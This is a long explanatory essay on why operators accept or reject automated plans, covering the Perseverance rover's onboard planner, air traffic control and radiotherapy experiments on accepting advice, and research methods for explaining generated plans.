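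Instrument teams did have the control they were promised, because they could narrow the window for any observation that depended on an exact time. When the software combined the windows of related activities, it originally kept only the times that suited all of them, because the developers did not want to break a promise and lose the teams' trust. This was stricter than the scientists needed. Hazelrig and colleagues write that it felt "draconian", and that the teams all accepted a looser method that should still work 99 percent of the time. The scientists evidently cared about their windows but did not distrust the planner in general, or they would have insisted on the stricter rule.

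The mission also discussed in advance what would make it return to the old method, and Hazelrig and colleagues list the criteria. A ten-hour shift on the first day was acceptable, but several single-sol plans in a row that each took 8 to 8.5 hours would prompt a reassessment. So would too many workarounds, which the team proposed to score by multiplying each one's complexity by its duration and adding up the results for each role. The team was least tolerant of heating problems, and almost any odd heating behaviour would probably have made it return to the old method. With such criteria, operators could agree to try the planner without committing to keep it.

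### The record so far

By 29 January 2025, the planner had carried out 257 plans covering 429 sols. The total had reached 384 plans and 656 sols by 25 September, according to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien 2025), and more than 400 plans and 700 sols by December, according to a later talk with the same title (Chien 2026). The mission has gone back to the old method only in special circumstances, such as software updates and solar conjunction, when the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and disrupts communications.

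Waldram counts 159 anomaly reports for the whole mission between the rollout and early 2025, of which 25 were related to Simple Planner. None of the 25 forced a return to the old method. The team counted broadly, including anything new in the way it worked. It caught far more of the problems on the ground than on the rover. Six reports involved activity failures, which were blamed mostly on the heating data that people prepared with new and imperfect tools. Gaines reports that flaws in the planner's own software contributed to two losses in the first year. In one, an activity failed to run, and in the other, the rover rejected a plan file.

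This is a good record for new software in charge of a rover, but the reports don't give a rate for the old method, so we can't tell which is more reliable. There is some evidence that flexible timing prevents failures. On sol 1250, near the coldest time of the year, part of the arm took nearly 30 minutes longer to warm up than predicted. Verma, Maimone and colleagues explain in *Robotic Operations During Perseverance’s First Extended Mission* that the old method would have tried to move the arm at the scheduled time and triggered a fault. The planner waited, which saved both the arm activity and a later drive.

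They estimate that in its first year the planner saved about 10 percent of the energy the rover's generator produced, mainly by keeping the computer awake for less time and reducing heating. It also added nearly 800 metres of driving. The largest savings came when planned activities failed. On sols 942 and 947, attempts to collect a rock sample stopped early, and the planner cancelled the heating and computer time for the work that depended on them. Each time this saved about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40 percent of the battery's capacity. The next plan included both a successful third attempt and a drive of more than 300 metres. They estimate that under the old method the team would have needed a day to recharge before trying again, and three more planning cycles to reach the same point.

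### Capabilities that stayed switched off

The mission never switched on several of the planner's abilities and does not intend to. Waldram lists managing the volume of data, lengthening activities other than drives, pausing an activity for a communications session, and using more complicated rules about how activities depend on each other. Another, called "switch groups", lets the planner choose between alternative versions of an activity. The reasons varied, but in each case the team judged that the benefit to operations did not justify the work of testing the feature and figuring out how to use it. Connell and colleagues add a general reason for restraint, which is that extra capabilities increase operators' mental load.

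The mission also did not use the planner's preferred times feature, which lets operators specify when an activity should ideally run within its allowed window. MAPGEN lacked such a feature, and its developers saw that as a shortcoming. Operators will evidently leave such a feature unused if they have more pressing things to test and learn.

The original rollout schedule had a third phase, meant to help shorten the planning day to five hours. Moffi and colleagues say the mission dropped it because the "simpler" version already met its objectives, although planning still took 6.5 hours on average.

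Some hardware is also poorly suited to flexible timing. Waldram gives the example of a heater for handling rock samples, whose switch puts extra load on the arm each time it operates. Operators have to force the rover to stay awake across several activities to avoid switching the heater on and off, whereas the planner normally puts the rover to sleep whenever it can.

### Results or predictability?

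Waldram attributes the operators' trust to the planner's results, writing that "the trust was established" once operators were used to constraints, the developers had confirmed that the ground tools encoded them correctly, and the mission was saving time and energy. The timing is consistent with this, since the planner took over on sol 934 and the first large saving came eight sols later. Scientists also saw benefits. When the rover filmed dust devils two hours earlier than planned, at a better time for seeing them, a scientist responded that "'optional' is our friend with OBP". Hazelrig and colleagues likewise write that an autonomous system needs plenty of "wins" to make up for the fear and doubt it causes when it goes wrong.

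However, nobody appears to have measured operators' trust in the planner. The whole mission switched to it on one date, so individual operators did not choose it, and their continued use of it is weak evidence of what they thought. Waldram also warned that supporting two ways of working would mean extra training and a greater risk of command errors, which would have made a permanent return to the old way of working unattractive.

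Operators may instead have accepted the planner because it could do little to surprise them. In the early months, the ground software automatically added constraints to every plan. These enforced an order, reduced the number of activities that could run at once, and limited how far an activity could shift. Connell and colleagues say that the extra development work was worthwhile "for trust building", so the predictability was deliberate. The constraints also let the team put basic functions into use while it was still testing the advanced ones.

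None of the published accounts mentions trouble after the restrictions were lifted in 2024, which suggests that operators did not need this predictability by then. But they already had months of experience with the planner, and may have needed it earlier. The restrictions could have made the planner acceptable long enough for its results to persuade people. The training and the expert in the shift probably helped too, but all of this happened together, so the effect of each part can't be determined from the rollout.

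The time windows that operators entered would better test whether trust grew with results. If it did, instrument teams should have widened their windows as the savings accumulated. A sudden narrowing when reordering began would suggest that the teams had relied on the fixed order. The mission should have these windows in its plan files, but the published accounts do not analyse them.

Even operators who trust the planner don't fully understand its behavior. Hazelrig and colleagues describe workarounds in the heating software that operators can't see and that occasionally make the rover seem to disobey the laws of physics. They say such failures shake experienced operators more than an ordinary command error, whose cause is easier to find. Operators tolerate this because of the benefits, which suggests that good results can make up for some opacity.

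With the change, operators also had to justify a range of times rather than the exact time they might have had to defend to colleagues after fixing a drive at, say, 12:00. The scientists had already agreed to any time within the windows for their own observations. This probably made the exact schedule less contentious, though the published accounts don't discuss it.

### What the caution cost

Waldram says that the first phase achieved many of the intended energy savings, but its restrictions constrained plans so tightly that neither the rover nor its operators could make full use of the planner. Lifting the restrictions became the team's top strategic priority. Without optional activities, the rover could save energy when work finished early but had little use for it that day, and its battery could store only a limited amount. Parjan and Gaines report that 20 percent of the savings in the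 first months went to waste for this reason.

The share was higher over the whole first year, when Verma and colleagues calculate that about half of the saved energy went unused. That was more than twice what the rover spent on driving in that time. The two estimates may not be strictly comparable, but the restrictions can't be the main cause, because they had ended by May 2024 and the year ran until September. Verma and colleagues largely blame cautious predictions made on Earth. In the plans, the battery regularly fell to its minimum charge, but on Mars its lowest charge stayed more than 12 percent above that, a difference that was enough energy for almost two hours of driving. Difficult terrain also ruled out some of the long drives that could have used the energy.

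The rover can adapt its schedule to the energy it actually has, but it can only choose from work that people selected using a pessimistic model. Optional activities partly get around this because, as Hazelrig and colleagues explain, they do not count against the ground model's energy limit, so operators can add them to a plan that has already reached it. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96 percent of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7 percent to the rover's other activities.

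## Aviation and radiotherapy: experiments on accepting and rejecting a plan

The Perseverance rollout changed several things at once. An experiment can keep the advice the same and change one condition, such as who participants are told produced it. Researchers have come closer to this in air traffic control, cancer treatment and airline flight planning, though with much simpler plans than a rover's.

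### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

In air traffic control, a "conflict" occurs when two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other, which in these experiments meant within five nautical miles at the same altitude. The controller resolves it by telling one of them to change heading or speed. Software can suggest the change, but Westin (2017) notes in *Strategic Conformance* that several attempts to introduce such software have failed because controllers were reluctant to accept its advice.

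Westin and his co-authors, Clark Borst and Brian Hilburn, suspected that controllers rejected advice because the software solved conflicts differently than they did. They used the term "strategic conformance" for how closely a program's apparent way of solving a problem matches the user's. To test its effect, the researchers needed software that solved each conflict just as a particular controller would. None existed, so they secretly used the controllers' own solutions.

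Sixteen air traffic controllers from Shannon in Ireland, with an average of two and a half years' experience, first resolved conflicts by hand in two-minute simulations. Two weeks later they worked through the same scenarios with what they believed was an automated adviser, and had 15 seconds to accept or reject each piece of advice. Half of the advice replayed the controller's own solution, and half replayed a colleague's different but working solution. The researchers had rotated the maps and renamed the points on them, and the controllers said afterwards that they hadn't recognised their own work.

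| | Own earlier solution | Colleague's solution |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 75.0% | 56.6% |
| Average response time | 4.9 seconds | 5.9 seconds |

The researchers had told the controllers that the advice would always resolve the conflict, though perhaps not in the best way. The controllers still rejected more than 40% of their colleagues' solutions.

Distrust of machines can't explain the 18-percentage-point gap between the columns, because the controllers thought all the advice came from the same program. They may have found a colleague's solution harder to follow, or they may have followed it easily but liked it less. The extra second they took to respond is consistent with either explanation.

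Controllers accepted 74.6 percent of the advice in heavy traffic and 57.0 percent in light traffic, which is some evidence that opacity wasn't the main reason they rejected advice. They had less attention to spare in heavy traffic, so if they had rejected advice mostly because they couldn't understand it, they should have rejected more of it then. Westin suggests that busy controllers accepted some advice without fully evaluating it.

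Controllers rejected 64 of 256 replays of their own solutions, or 25 percent, which was the result that most surprised the researchers. (TU Delft's project page, *MUFASA 2*, gives the number as 61.) One possible reason is that people don't solve the same problem the same way every time. *Air Traffic Controller Decision-Making Consistency and Consensus in Conflict Solution Performance* (Westin, Hilburn and Borst, 2015) tested this by having trainees and experienced controllers solve the same conflict more than once. In a later analysis, Westin found that controllers were consistent in their general approach, such as whether to send an aircraft in front of another or behind it, but less consistent about details such as whether to turn an aircraft left or right, and by how much.

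A replay could therefore follow a controller's usual approach and still give a heading they would not choose that day. Controllers had also always solved the conflicts by hand first, so they may have thought of something better since. Inconsistency and learning probably account for some of the rejections, so the 25 percent is best read as an upper limit on how often controllers rejected their own solutions because they distrusted the machine.

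### The same advice from a person or a machine

To test distrust more directly, the researchers ran a second simulation with five experienced Swedish controllers. The screen labelled the source of the advice "Human" in one session and "Automation" in the other. The advice again consisted of replays, so neither label described all of it accurately in the sense the controllers assumed.

The controllers accepted 19 of the 20 pieces of advice and rejected only one, a controller's own solution labelled "Automation". In a questionnaire afterwards, three of the five controllers leaned towards the human adviser and tended to rate its solutions as safer, while the other two were neutral on every question. Some controllers had a mild bias against the machine, but it made almost no difference to which advice they accepted.

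With five participants and almost no rejections, the experiment could have detected only a very large effect. Acceptance also did not always mean approval, since two of the five said they had accepted advice they disagreed with.

Westin's review of earlier research suggests that distrust of machines is often a reaction to their mistakes. Before using an automated adviser, people tend to expect more of it than of a human one. When it makes an error, they lose more trust in it than they would in a person, and they take longer to regain it. This fits the view of Perseverance's engineers that an autonomous system needs plenty of "wins" to make up for its failures. Users could therefore lose trust in a planner after a few odd plans, even if its overall record matched a human colleague's.

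The same review found that as people gain experience with a program, their reliance on it comes to reflect its actual performance. In one study, controllers kept using a program that warned of conflicts even though 45 percent of its alarms were false. They compensated by checking the raw data themselves.

Most of this research tested students on simple, unfamiliar tasks. Professionals have more confidence in their own judgement, and may start out expecting less of a machine. The evidence therefore suggests that distrust does influence people's decisions, though its influence can change. It gives little reason to think that skilled operators reject plans simply because a machine made them.

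### More information, but not more agreement

If controllers reject advice because they can't understand it, a more informative display should increase acceptance. Westin tested this with nine Swedish trainees and two displays. The simpler display marked the headings that would lead to a conflict at the aircraft's current speed. The second marked them for every speed the aircraft could fly, which made it easier to see where the conflicting aircraft was and which other solutions might work.

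The trainees said the richer display helped them better understand why the software suggested a solution, but was more cluttered. They accepted 13 of 18 pieces of advice with each display. They accepted 14 of 18 replays of their own solutions and 12 of 18 of a colleague's contrasting solutions, a difference that was not statistically significant.

This is weak evidence against opacity as a cause of rejection. The sample was small, and the richer display helped explain the traffic but not the reason for choosing one solution over another. The richer display also led trainees to solve more conflicts by changing speed, so their own solutions, which the researchers had recorded with the simpler display, may no longer have been the ones they preferred.

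A larger experiment in 2022 used advice from machine-learning models and included written explanations. Westin, Borst and colleagues recruited 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden and analysed the results of 32 (*Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*). The controllers first resolved conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later they received three kinds of advice: one based on their own solutions, one on the whole group's solutions, and one on a calculation that ignored their preferences and aimed for short detours and safe distances.

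The display had three levels of detail. The first was a line showing the new heading, the second added a diagram of the headings and speeds to avoid, and the third added a sentence that included the intended distance between the aircraft. Controllers could accept the advice unchanged, adjust the heading slightly, or make a bigger change. The Swedish group could also reject the advice completely.

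Controllers did not consistently agree most with personal advice. In one Italian scenario, they agreed most with the optimised advice. In Sweden, they agreed more with personal advice than with group advice in one scenario, and than with optimised advice in the other. One likely reason is that the optimised advice differed between the countries. In Italy it came early and kept the aircraft about seven nautical miles apart, while in Sweden it came late and kept them more than ten nautical miles apart. The personal advice was also based on only six solutions to each conflict, and most controllers had varied their solutions.

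The extra detail had no overall effect on acceptance, though the data leaned towards a negative one. The researchers then divided the controllers by how much distance they usually left between aircraft. Those whose habits were close to the optimised advice tended to respond to it as well or better when they saw more detail, while the others tended to like it less and change it more. In one Swedish scenario with the written explanation, the first group typically changed the planned distance by about one nautical mile, and the second by more than three.

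These groups had only seven or nine people each, and the researchers made many comparisons, so some differences may be due to chance. The pattern still fits the unencoded-preference explanation. The optimised model did not represent how much distance each controller wanted, and a clearer explanation made the mismatch easier to notice. Westin and colleagues conclude that designers should judge an explanation by whether it helps people make an informed decision, because understanding advice better can give people a reason to reject it.

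### Radiotherapy plans for real patients

Nobody could be harmed in these simulations. In 2021, McIntosh and colleagues published a study in *Nature Medicine*, conducted at the Princess Margaret Cancer Centre in Toronto, that compared doctors' choices in a simulation with their choices for patients awaiting treatment. A radiotherapy plan sets out how a machine will deliver the intended dose of radiation to a tumour and as little as possible to nearby organs. The program in the study learned to make such plans from those of earlier patients, according to Clinical Research News' *AI-Generated Treatment Planning Algorithm Meets Real-World Medicine* (2021).

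For each prostate cancer patient, doctors compared a plan from the program with one from a human specialist, without being told which was which. They judged whether each plan was acceptable and then chose between them. The first phase was a simulation using patients who had already been treated. In the second phase, the patient received the plan the doctor chose.

| | Simulation | Real treatment |
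|---|---|---|
| Doctors rated the program's plan acceptable | 92% | 86% |
| Doctors chose the program's plan | 83% | 61% |

The fall in the first row is small enough to be due to chance, but the fall in the second is statistically significant. Doctors thus still found the program's plans acceptable but chose them less often when the plan would be used to treat a patient, though still more often than the human plans. *Exploring the Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Management of Prostate Cancer*, a review, reports that overall 89 percent of the program's plans were judged acceptable and 72 percent were chosen. It also reports that the program cut the median time for the whole planning process from 118 hours to 47.

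The doctors weren't told which plans came from the program, so distrust could have contributed to the fall only if they recognised those plans by their appearance, or thought they did. Opacity is also an unlikely cause, because the doctors compared the same two kinds of plan in both phases. Press coverage mostly treated the fall as a matter of trust, as in the hospital network's own announcement, UHN's *AI outperforms humans in creating cancer treatments but do doctors trust it*.

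The study gives more support to the idea that people reject plans because they have to answer for the result. If so, someone will accept a plan in a rehearsal and avoid it when the decision is real. *Machine learning model creates treatment plans for patients with prostate cancer* (Gormely, 2021) reports that McIntosh himself believes clinicians become more hesitant when lives are at stake. But responsibility alone doesn't explain why doctors moved towards the human plans, since they had to answer for whichever plan they chose. They may have become more cautious and preferred features they were used to seeing, which human plans probably had more often.

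Preferences that were not encoded in the program could have had the same effect. A doctor choosing for a current patient may think harder about that person's other illnesses or which side effects would trouble them most. If the program's model did not account for these, the human plan might have been the better choice.

The two phases differed in more than their stakes. UroToday's *Clinical integration of machine learning for curative intent radiation treatment* (2022), a report of a talk by one of the researchers, describes three reviewers assessing plans for 17 patients and then seven oncologists assessing plans for 50. Some of the fall may reflect differences in the doctors' preferences. The human specialists may also have taken more care over plans that would compete with a program's for a patient about to be treated. A cleaner test would have the same doctors judge the same pairs of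 plans, and tell them for only half of the pairs that their choice would be used for treatment.

Bassett (2021) notes in *AI for Radiation Therapy Works, but Is it Fully Trusted?* that two of the researchers, McIntosh and Tom Purdie, received royalties from a maker of planning software. The royalties are a reason for some caution about the favourable quality ratings, but they make the fall in use more credible, because that finding did not help to sell the software.

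The hesitation may not have lasted. Purdie told Clinical Research News that using the program's plans later became the norm. This could mean that good results convinced the doctors, as they seem to have convinced Perseverance's team, but a hospital can also make a program routine before all its doctors are convinced. Vapiwala, who commented on the study for Bassett's article, said clinics were adopting narrower tools more readily, such as programs that outline organs on scans. Perseverance's team likewise let software schedule heating and sleep long before letting it schedule the science.

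Newer radiotherapy studies provide more evidence about the quality of automated plans than about whether doctors choose them. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer*, a 2025 study, found that a one-click process produced clinically feasible plans that differed from human plans no more than human planners' plans differ from each other. The Toronto results suggest that such a finding doesn't predict how often doctors will choose the automated plans.

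Plans counted as "acceptable" may still need substantial editing. *A review of artificial intelligence in brachytherapy*, also from 2025, describes an earlier program for planning brachytherapy (treatment with radioactive implants) in prostate patients. Its plans were acceptable in 90 percent of cases, with 60 percent needing minor changes and 30 percent major ones. Those two figures add up to 90, so apparently no plan was ready to use unchanged.

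### A poor route that pilots accepted

The opposite error is to accept a plan that should be rejected. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) studied how this happens among 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots thought aloud while rerouting a simulated flight around bad weather in four cases.

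Three groups of ten pilots each used a different version of the planning software. In the first, pilots sketched routes on a map, and the software calculated details such as fuel and arrival time. The second could also find a route within limits the pilot set on turbulence and rain. The third had the same features as the second but automatically suggested a route at the start of each case.

In the third case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers made sure the automatic suggestion was poor. The software treated weather forecasts as certain, so it proposed an eastern route through a gap between two severe storms. A western route was safer because, as pilots know, storms in that region can grow quickly and close such a gap.

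| Version | Pilots who chose the eastern route |
|---|---|
| Sketching only | 1 of 10 |
| Suggestion on request | 3 of 10 |
| Automatic suggestion | 4 of 10 |

The trend is in the expected direction, but the numbers are small. If the version made no difference, a gap as large as the one between the first and last rows would still occur about 30 percent of the time.

The first case provides stronger evidence that suggestions affected how pilots thought. The software's route passed fairly close to a storm, on its north side. Nine of ten pilots chose this route in each of the two groups that could get suggestions, compared with two of ten in the group that only sketched. Six in that group stayed farther from the storm. The difference was statistically significant, although all the routes were reasonable.

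Layton and colleagues trace the difference to the point where the flight could turn south towards its destination. Pilots who sketched had to choose each leg of the route in turn, so they zoomed in on that point, saw how close the next leg came to the storm, and began to consider whether the forecast might be wrong. The other pilots mostly looked at a finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine. The researchers admit that they made the same oversight, because they had not expected uncertainty about the storm to matter in this case.

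They argue that "overreliance" is too shallow an explanation. In the case with the poor suggestion, nine of the ten pilots who automatically received it also explored a different kind of route, more than in either of the other groups. Several rejected the western route only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence near its end, then went back to the software's route without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that the western route was better.

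One reason operators give for rejecting plans is that the model leaves out something they know. These pilots knew that forecasts can be wrong, which the model did not account for, yet they accepted the plan. Their knowledge helped only if something prompted them to apply it to the route they were considering. The experiment is also some evidence against general distrust as an explanation, because experienced professionals readily took a machine's advice. It is weaker evidence about the effect of accountability, since the flights were simulated and the pilots did not have to defend their routes to a dispatcher or a crew.

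Pilots who had to sketch their own routes without suggestions also made poor choices. In the second case, four of the ten who sketched chose a southern route into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3 percent more fuel than going north. Of the 20 pilots with access to suggestions, 19 went north. In the third case, one pilot sketched a route around the entire storm that used 24 percent more fuel than the western route, and another came up with the poor eastern route without any suggestion.

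Layton and colleagues therefore recommend that the software keep proposing routes but offer the best of each kind, such as one north of the storm and one south of it. Choosing between them might make pilots look at the weather along each. The researchers did not test this, and they warn that pilots might consider only the routes offered and miss a better one, or fail to notice that all of them are poor.

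## Methods of explaining a plan and experiments on their effects

Layton and colleagues recommended comparison for pilots, and researchers in automated planning have turned it into a general method of explanation. The user supplies an alternative to compare with the system's plan. Other methods correct the user's mistaken assumptions or choose a plan that people will find unsurprising. Unlike Crosscheck, these methods don't depend on how one particular scheduler works.

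### Planning again with the user's alternative

People who ask why a planner chose an action often have a different action in mind. Fox, Long and Magazzeni (2017), in *Explainable Planning*, argue that "because it got me closer to the goal" therefore doesn't answer the question. They propose what researchers call a contrastive explanation, in which the software plans again with the user's alternative required and compares the new plan with the original.

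In the earlier example, Plan B puts the arm activity after the drive and ends at 14:30. If an operator asks why the arm activity doesn't come first, the software adds a constraint that the activity must end before the drive starts. The planner can then return Plan A, which ends at 13:30. The comparison shows no advantage to Plan B, so the operator can use Plan A instead.

Fox and colleagues try the method on a test problem in which two rovers must send back rock data, soil data, and a picture. In the original plan, Rover 0 samples the rock and Rover 1 does the rest, and the whole plan takes about 53 units of time. A user asks why Rover 0 takes the rock sample. With that option removed, the planner gives every task to Rover 1, and the plan takes about 63 units. This answers the user's question, but the user may now ask why Rover 1 does everything. If the plan must include Rover 0, the planner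 sends it on a pointless drive. If Rover 0 must achieve one of the other goals, the planner finds no plan.

The reason is in the problem definition. Rover 0 cannot reach the soil, and only Rover 1 has a suitable camera for the picture. The new plans did not include this information, so a user would have had to work it out. A contrastive explanation shows how much worse a change would make the plan, which is often easier to establish than why it would be worse.

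If the software inserts the user's action and plans onward from there, the planner may undo the action and return to the original plan, leaving the question unanswered. To prevent this, Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turn the question into a constraint on the whole problem. The user can then ask about the resulting plan, which adds a second constraint, and continue until satisfied with the explanation or with one of the plans.

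To find out what people ask, they showed 15 participants videos of plans for three scenarios. The participants asked 168 questions, of which 157 were "why" questions:

| Question | Number |
|---|---|
| Why is this action in the plan? | 75 |
| Why this action here and not another one? | 35 |
| Why this time or this order? | 24 |
| Why is that action not in the plan? | 17 |
| Other questions, or questions not about the plan | 17 |

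Only a tenth of these questions concerned a missing action, although Perseverance's developers had expected omissions to cause most of the confusion. The difference probably arises because a rover's plan usually leaves out something that somebody wanted, whereas plans for standard planning problems must achieve every goal. People's questions may also change with experience. Krarup and colleagues describe a project on automated drilling in which users first asked about the model in general, to check that it was correct, and asked about particular actions only once they trusted it.

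Planning again is usually quick. In a test with 840 randomly generated questions, the typical extra planning time was under four seconds for every problem. But in 86 cases, the planner found no plan within the time limit of three to six minutes. Such a failure does not prove that the user's alternative is impossible, and an operator who treats it as proof may give up a good idea.

Some of the random alternatives led to better plans than the original. One reduced a plan's duration from about 256 units to 171. The planner had not found the best plan for its own model, and an extra constraint happened to lead it to a better one. An operator who challenges a plan can therefore be right even when the model contains everything that matters.

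### Correcting the user's model

*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) addresses plans that are best according to the planner's model but may look wasteful to someone with different beliefs about the robot or its surroundings. Model reconciliation finds the smallest correction to that person's beliefs that makes the plan look best to them too.

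Write M<sub>P</sub> for the planner's model and M<sub>U</sub> for the user's. C(π, M) is the cost of plan π according to model M, and C*(M) is the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The planner's plan π is optimal in its own model, so C(π, M<sub>P</sub>) = C*(M<sub>P</sub>). An explanation is a set of changes E that turns M<sub>U</sub> into a corrected model M′ for which

C(π, M′) = C*(M′)

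Each change must bring the user's model closer to the planner's. It can add or remove a fact about the starting situation, a goal, a condition that an action needs, an effect of an action, or a cost. The method looks for the smallest E that satisfies the equation.

Chakraborti and colleagues define the problem for plans without clock times, but the rover's day can illustrate it. Suppose that everyone wants the rover to finish early, so plans are compared by the number of minutes from 10:00 to the end of the last activity. Unlike the planner's model, the reviewer's model lacks the 30-minute gap between imaging and the drive, and it has a rule against using the camera and the arm at the same time. Plan A ends at 13:30, but the reviewer thinks the drive could start at 11:30 and end at 13:00.

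| Model | Cost of Plan A | Cost of the cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|
| Planner's model | 210 | 210 |
| Reviewer's model | 210 | 180 |
| Reviewer's model, after correcting the rule about the camera and arm | 210 | 180 |
| Reviewer's model, after adding the gap | 210 | 210 |

The smallest explanation is that the drive must start at least 30 minutes after imaging ends. The software need not mention the disagreement about the camera and the arm, because it doesn't affect the plan.

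A minimal explanation can stop working when the user learns more. Chakraborti and colleagues give the example of a Fetch robot that must tuck in its arm and lower its torso before moving, or it may topple over. Tucking the arm also lowers the torso. A user who knows none of this wonders why the robot tucks its arm, and it is enough to tell them that moving requires a tucked arm. If the user later learns that moving also requires a lowered torso, the plan appears to lack a step for lowering it. A longer explanation avoids this by stating that moving requires a lowered torso and that tucking the arm lowers the torso.

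The search for a minimal explanation can be slow. On four block-stacking problems with ten differences between the models, it took between 48 seconds and almost two hours. There may also be several equally small explanations, and the survey *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) notes that users do not value them equally.

The method needs more information about the user than a mission is likely to have. Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software already has the user's model, though they acknowledge that in practice the software would have to learn it. Chan, Argueta and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Computer Interaction Glow Up*, interviewed ten operators of Curiosity and Perseverance and found that the teams worked out what they wanted gradually, as scientists and engineers negotiated, so there may be no settled model to correct at the start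 of a planning day.

The method also assumes that people can find the best plan in their own model as well as the planner can, so it leaves out a common reason for opacity. Krarup and colleagues point out that a person may share the planner's model completely and still find the plan too complicated to follow quickly. MAPGEN's operators knew the rover well, so telling them more facts about it might not have made a complete generated plan easier to explain.

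### Choosing a plan that people expect

The software can avoid some explanations by choosing a different plan. Researchers call a plan "explicable" if it is nearly as good as the best plan in the person's model. It must also work in the planner's model, though it may be a poor choice there.

Suppose a reviewer believes that the drive must wait an hour after imaging, although the planner's model requires only half an hour. If the drive starts at 12:30, the reviewer has no reason to question the plan, but the rover finishes at 14:00 instead of 13:30. If a reviewer believes instead that no gap is necessary, the planner cannot produce the plan they expect, because it would violate the planner's model.

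The software can also compromise, with a plan that is somewhat more expensive and needs a shorter explanation. Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) used all three kinds of plan in a follow-up to their 2017 paper, in which a robot searches a damaged building for a person outside who has an outdated map. The averages were:

| Plan | Corrections to explain | Cost in the robot's model |
|---|---|---|
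| Best for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| Expected by the person | None | 16 |

Avoiding explanation altogether nearly tripled the plan's cost, though some of the difference may come from the maps, since not every map had all three kinds of plan. Accepting a costlier plan to avoid explaining it would also be a bad trade on a rover whose team is already arguing over energy, unless a surprising plan would take up even more time at the approval meeting.

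### When the user's model is the better one

Model reconciliation treats the planner's model as correct. In the earlier example of a waived rule, a camera engineer knew that the morning would be cold enough to make the gap before the drive unnecessary. If she asked why the drive was scheduled for 12:00, the software would output the rule requiring a 30-minute gap. It would treat this as a correction to her model, even though her model was more accurate that day.

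The answer could still be useful because it identifies the assumption on which she and the software disagree. She can recognise that the assumption is false and ask the team to waive the rule. Chakraborti and colleagues note that a person may respond to an explanation by arguing for a change to the robot's model, but their method does not make that change. A less expert reviewer might accept the correction.

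Preferences cause a similar problem. If the software treated the operators' unencoded preference for an early finish as a difference to reconcile, it would "correct" them by stating that finishing early does not matter. This would make Plan B look as good as Plan A without making it any better for the battery. Krarup and colleagues observe that researchers working on model reconciliation have given little attention to preferences.

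Contrastive explanation leaves more room for the user to be right. Krarup and colleagues assume that the user and the planner agree about the actions, the objects and the goal, but may differ over constraints and preferences. They accept that the user may end up convinced that their own plan is better than any the planner can produce. Every new plan must still satisfy the original model, however. If the engineer asked for the drive at 11:30, the planner would find no plan while the gap rule was in force. She would need a conflict set, or a tool that let her switch off the rule, to find out why.

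A planner designed to match people's expectations may benefit from their knowledge by accident. If the reviewer who expects an hour's gap knows that the camera is cooling slowly, the later drive is the safer plan. But the planner would choose it only because the reviewer expects it, so its next plan could be unsafe if the reviewer doesn't know about the camera.

This is another reason to follow Westin and colleagues' recommendation to judge an explanation by whether it helps people decide well, not by whether they accept the plan. An explanation that persuades the camera engineer to accept the plan makes her decision worse.

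### Experiments with maps and warehouses

Krarup and colleagues tested their system with 20 volunteers, who questioned a plan for warehouse robots while imagining that they worked in the warehouse. All of them saw the original and new plans side by side, but only half saw the differences and costs highlighted. Volunteers with highlighting asked an average of 5.1 questions, and those without it asked 3.7. Median satisfaction with the explanations, on a five-point scale, was 4 with highlighting and 3 without.

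The researchers report a highly significant difference, but the figure they give is too extreme for a comparison of 20 people. The test seems to have counted every answer separately, although each person gave several. The experiment also compared two ways of displaying a contrastive explanation, rather than comparing an explanation with no explanation. It measured how satisfied people were, not whether they understood the plan correctly or made better decisions. Some participants still wanted to know the logic behind particular actions, which fits the limitation in the two-rover example.

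Chakraborti and colleagues came closer to measuring decisions in their 2018 experiments. In the first, 22 participants played the robot and explained 12 routes by marking changes on a teammate's outdated map. Twelve participants only had to show that the route worked and was the best one, and they most often marked every difference between the maps. The other ten also had to use as little information as possible, and they mostly produced the kind of minimal explanation that the software computes. Both groups were more confident that the map corrections were necessary than that they were sufficient. Many participants added written comments, and some compared the cost of the route with that of alternatives, thus combining model reconciliation with contrastive explanation on their own.

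In the second experiment, 27 participants played the person outside. For each of 12 maps, they judged whether the robot's route was the best one or merely workable. They gained 50 points for a correct judgement, lost 20 for a wrong one, and could pass without a penalty. Each request for an explanation deducted 5 points, so participants had a reason to ask only when unsure. They received a $10 fee and up to $10 more for good scores.

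Chakraborti and colleagues found that participants who asked for explanations judged the great majority of routes correctly. Some explanations covered only the actions in the plan, and on certain maps these proved that the route would work but not that it was the best one. Participants usually noticed this and concluded only that the route would work. Their judgments are better evidence of understanding than satisfaction ratings, because participants had to use the explanations to reach answers that could be wrong.

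In a separate questionnaire, most participants strongly agreed that their trust in the robot had increased. The robot's map was always accurate and all its routes were workable, although the instructions included a 400-point penalty for approving an unworkable route. More trust was therefore appropriate, but the experiment could not show whether participants would have noticed an error in the map. It also had no group that judged the same unexpected routes without any chance of an explanation, so it is unclear how much the explanations contributed to the correct answers.

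Participants also asked for explanations in about a third of the cases where the route was already the best one on their own map. The researchers attribute this partly to the scoring, which rewarded caution, and partly to the effort of finding the best route. Participants evidently could not always recognise the best plan even with the map in front of them. The maps were small, and the best plan for a rover's full day would be much harder to recognise.

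### Operators planning a visit to Triton

Spacecraft operators rarely take part in such experiments. *Operations for Autonomous Spacecraft*, by Castano, Vaquero and colleagues, describes an exception, a study at JPL that used an imaginary mission to Neptune and its moon Triton. Four of the six participants worked on real missions, and the other two were members of the research team. Over three days they chose goals for the spacecraft, examined predictions of what it would do, and reconstructed what it had done.

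The tools were mock-ups that a facilitator clicked through at the participants' request. The tools predicted many possible outcomes instead of explaining one plan. Early in the process, the participants saw a rough estimate. Later they saw the results of 10,000 simulations, with similar cases grouped together, and the probability of achieving each goal. Perseverance's team had once planned something similar.

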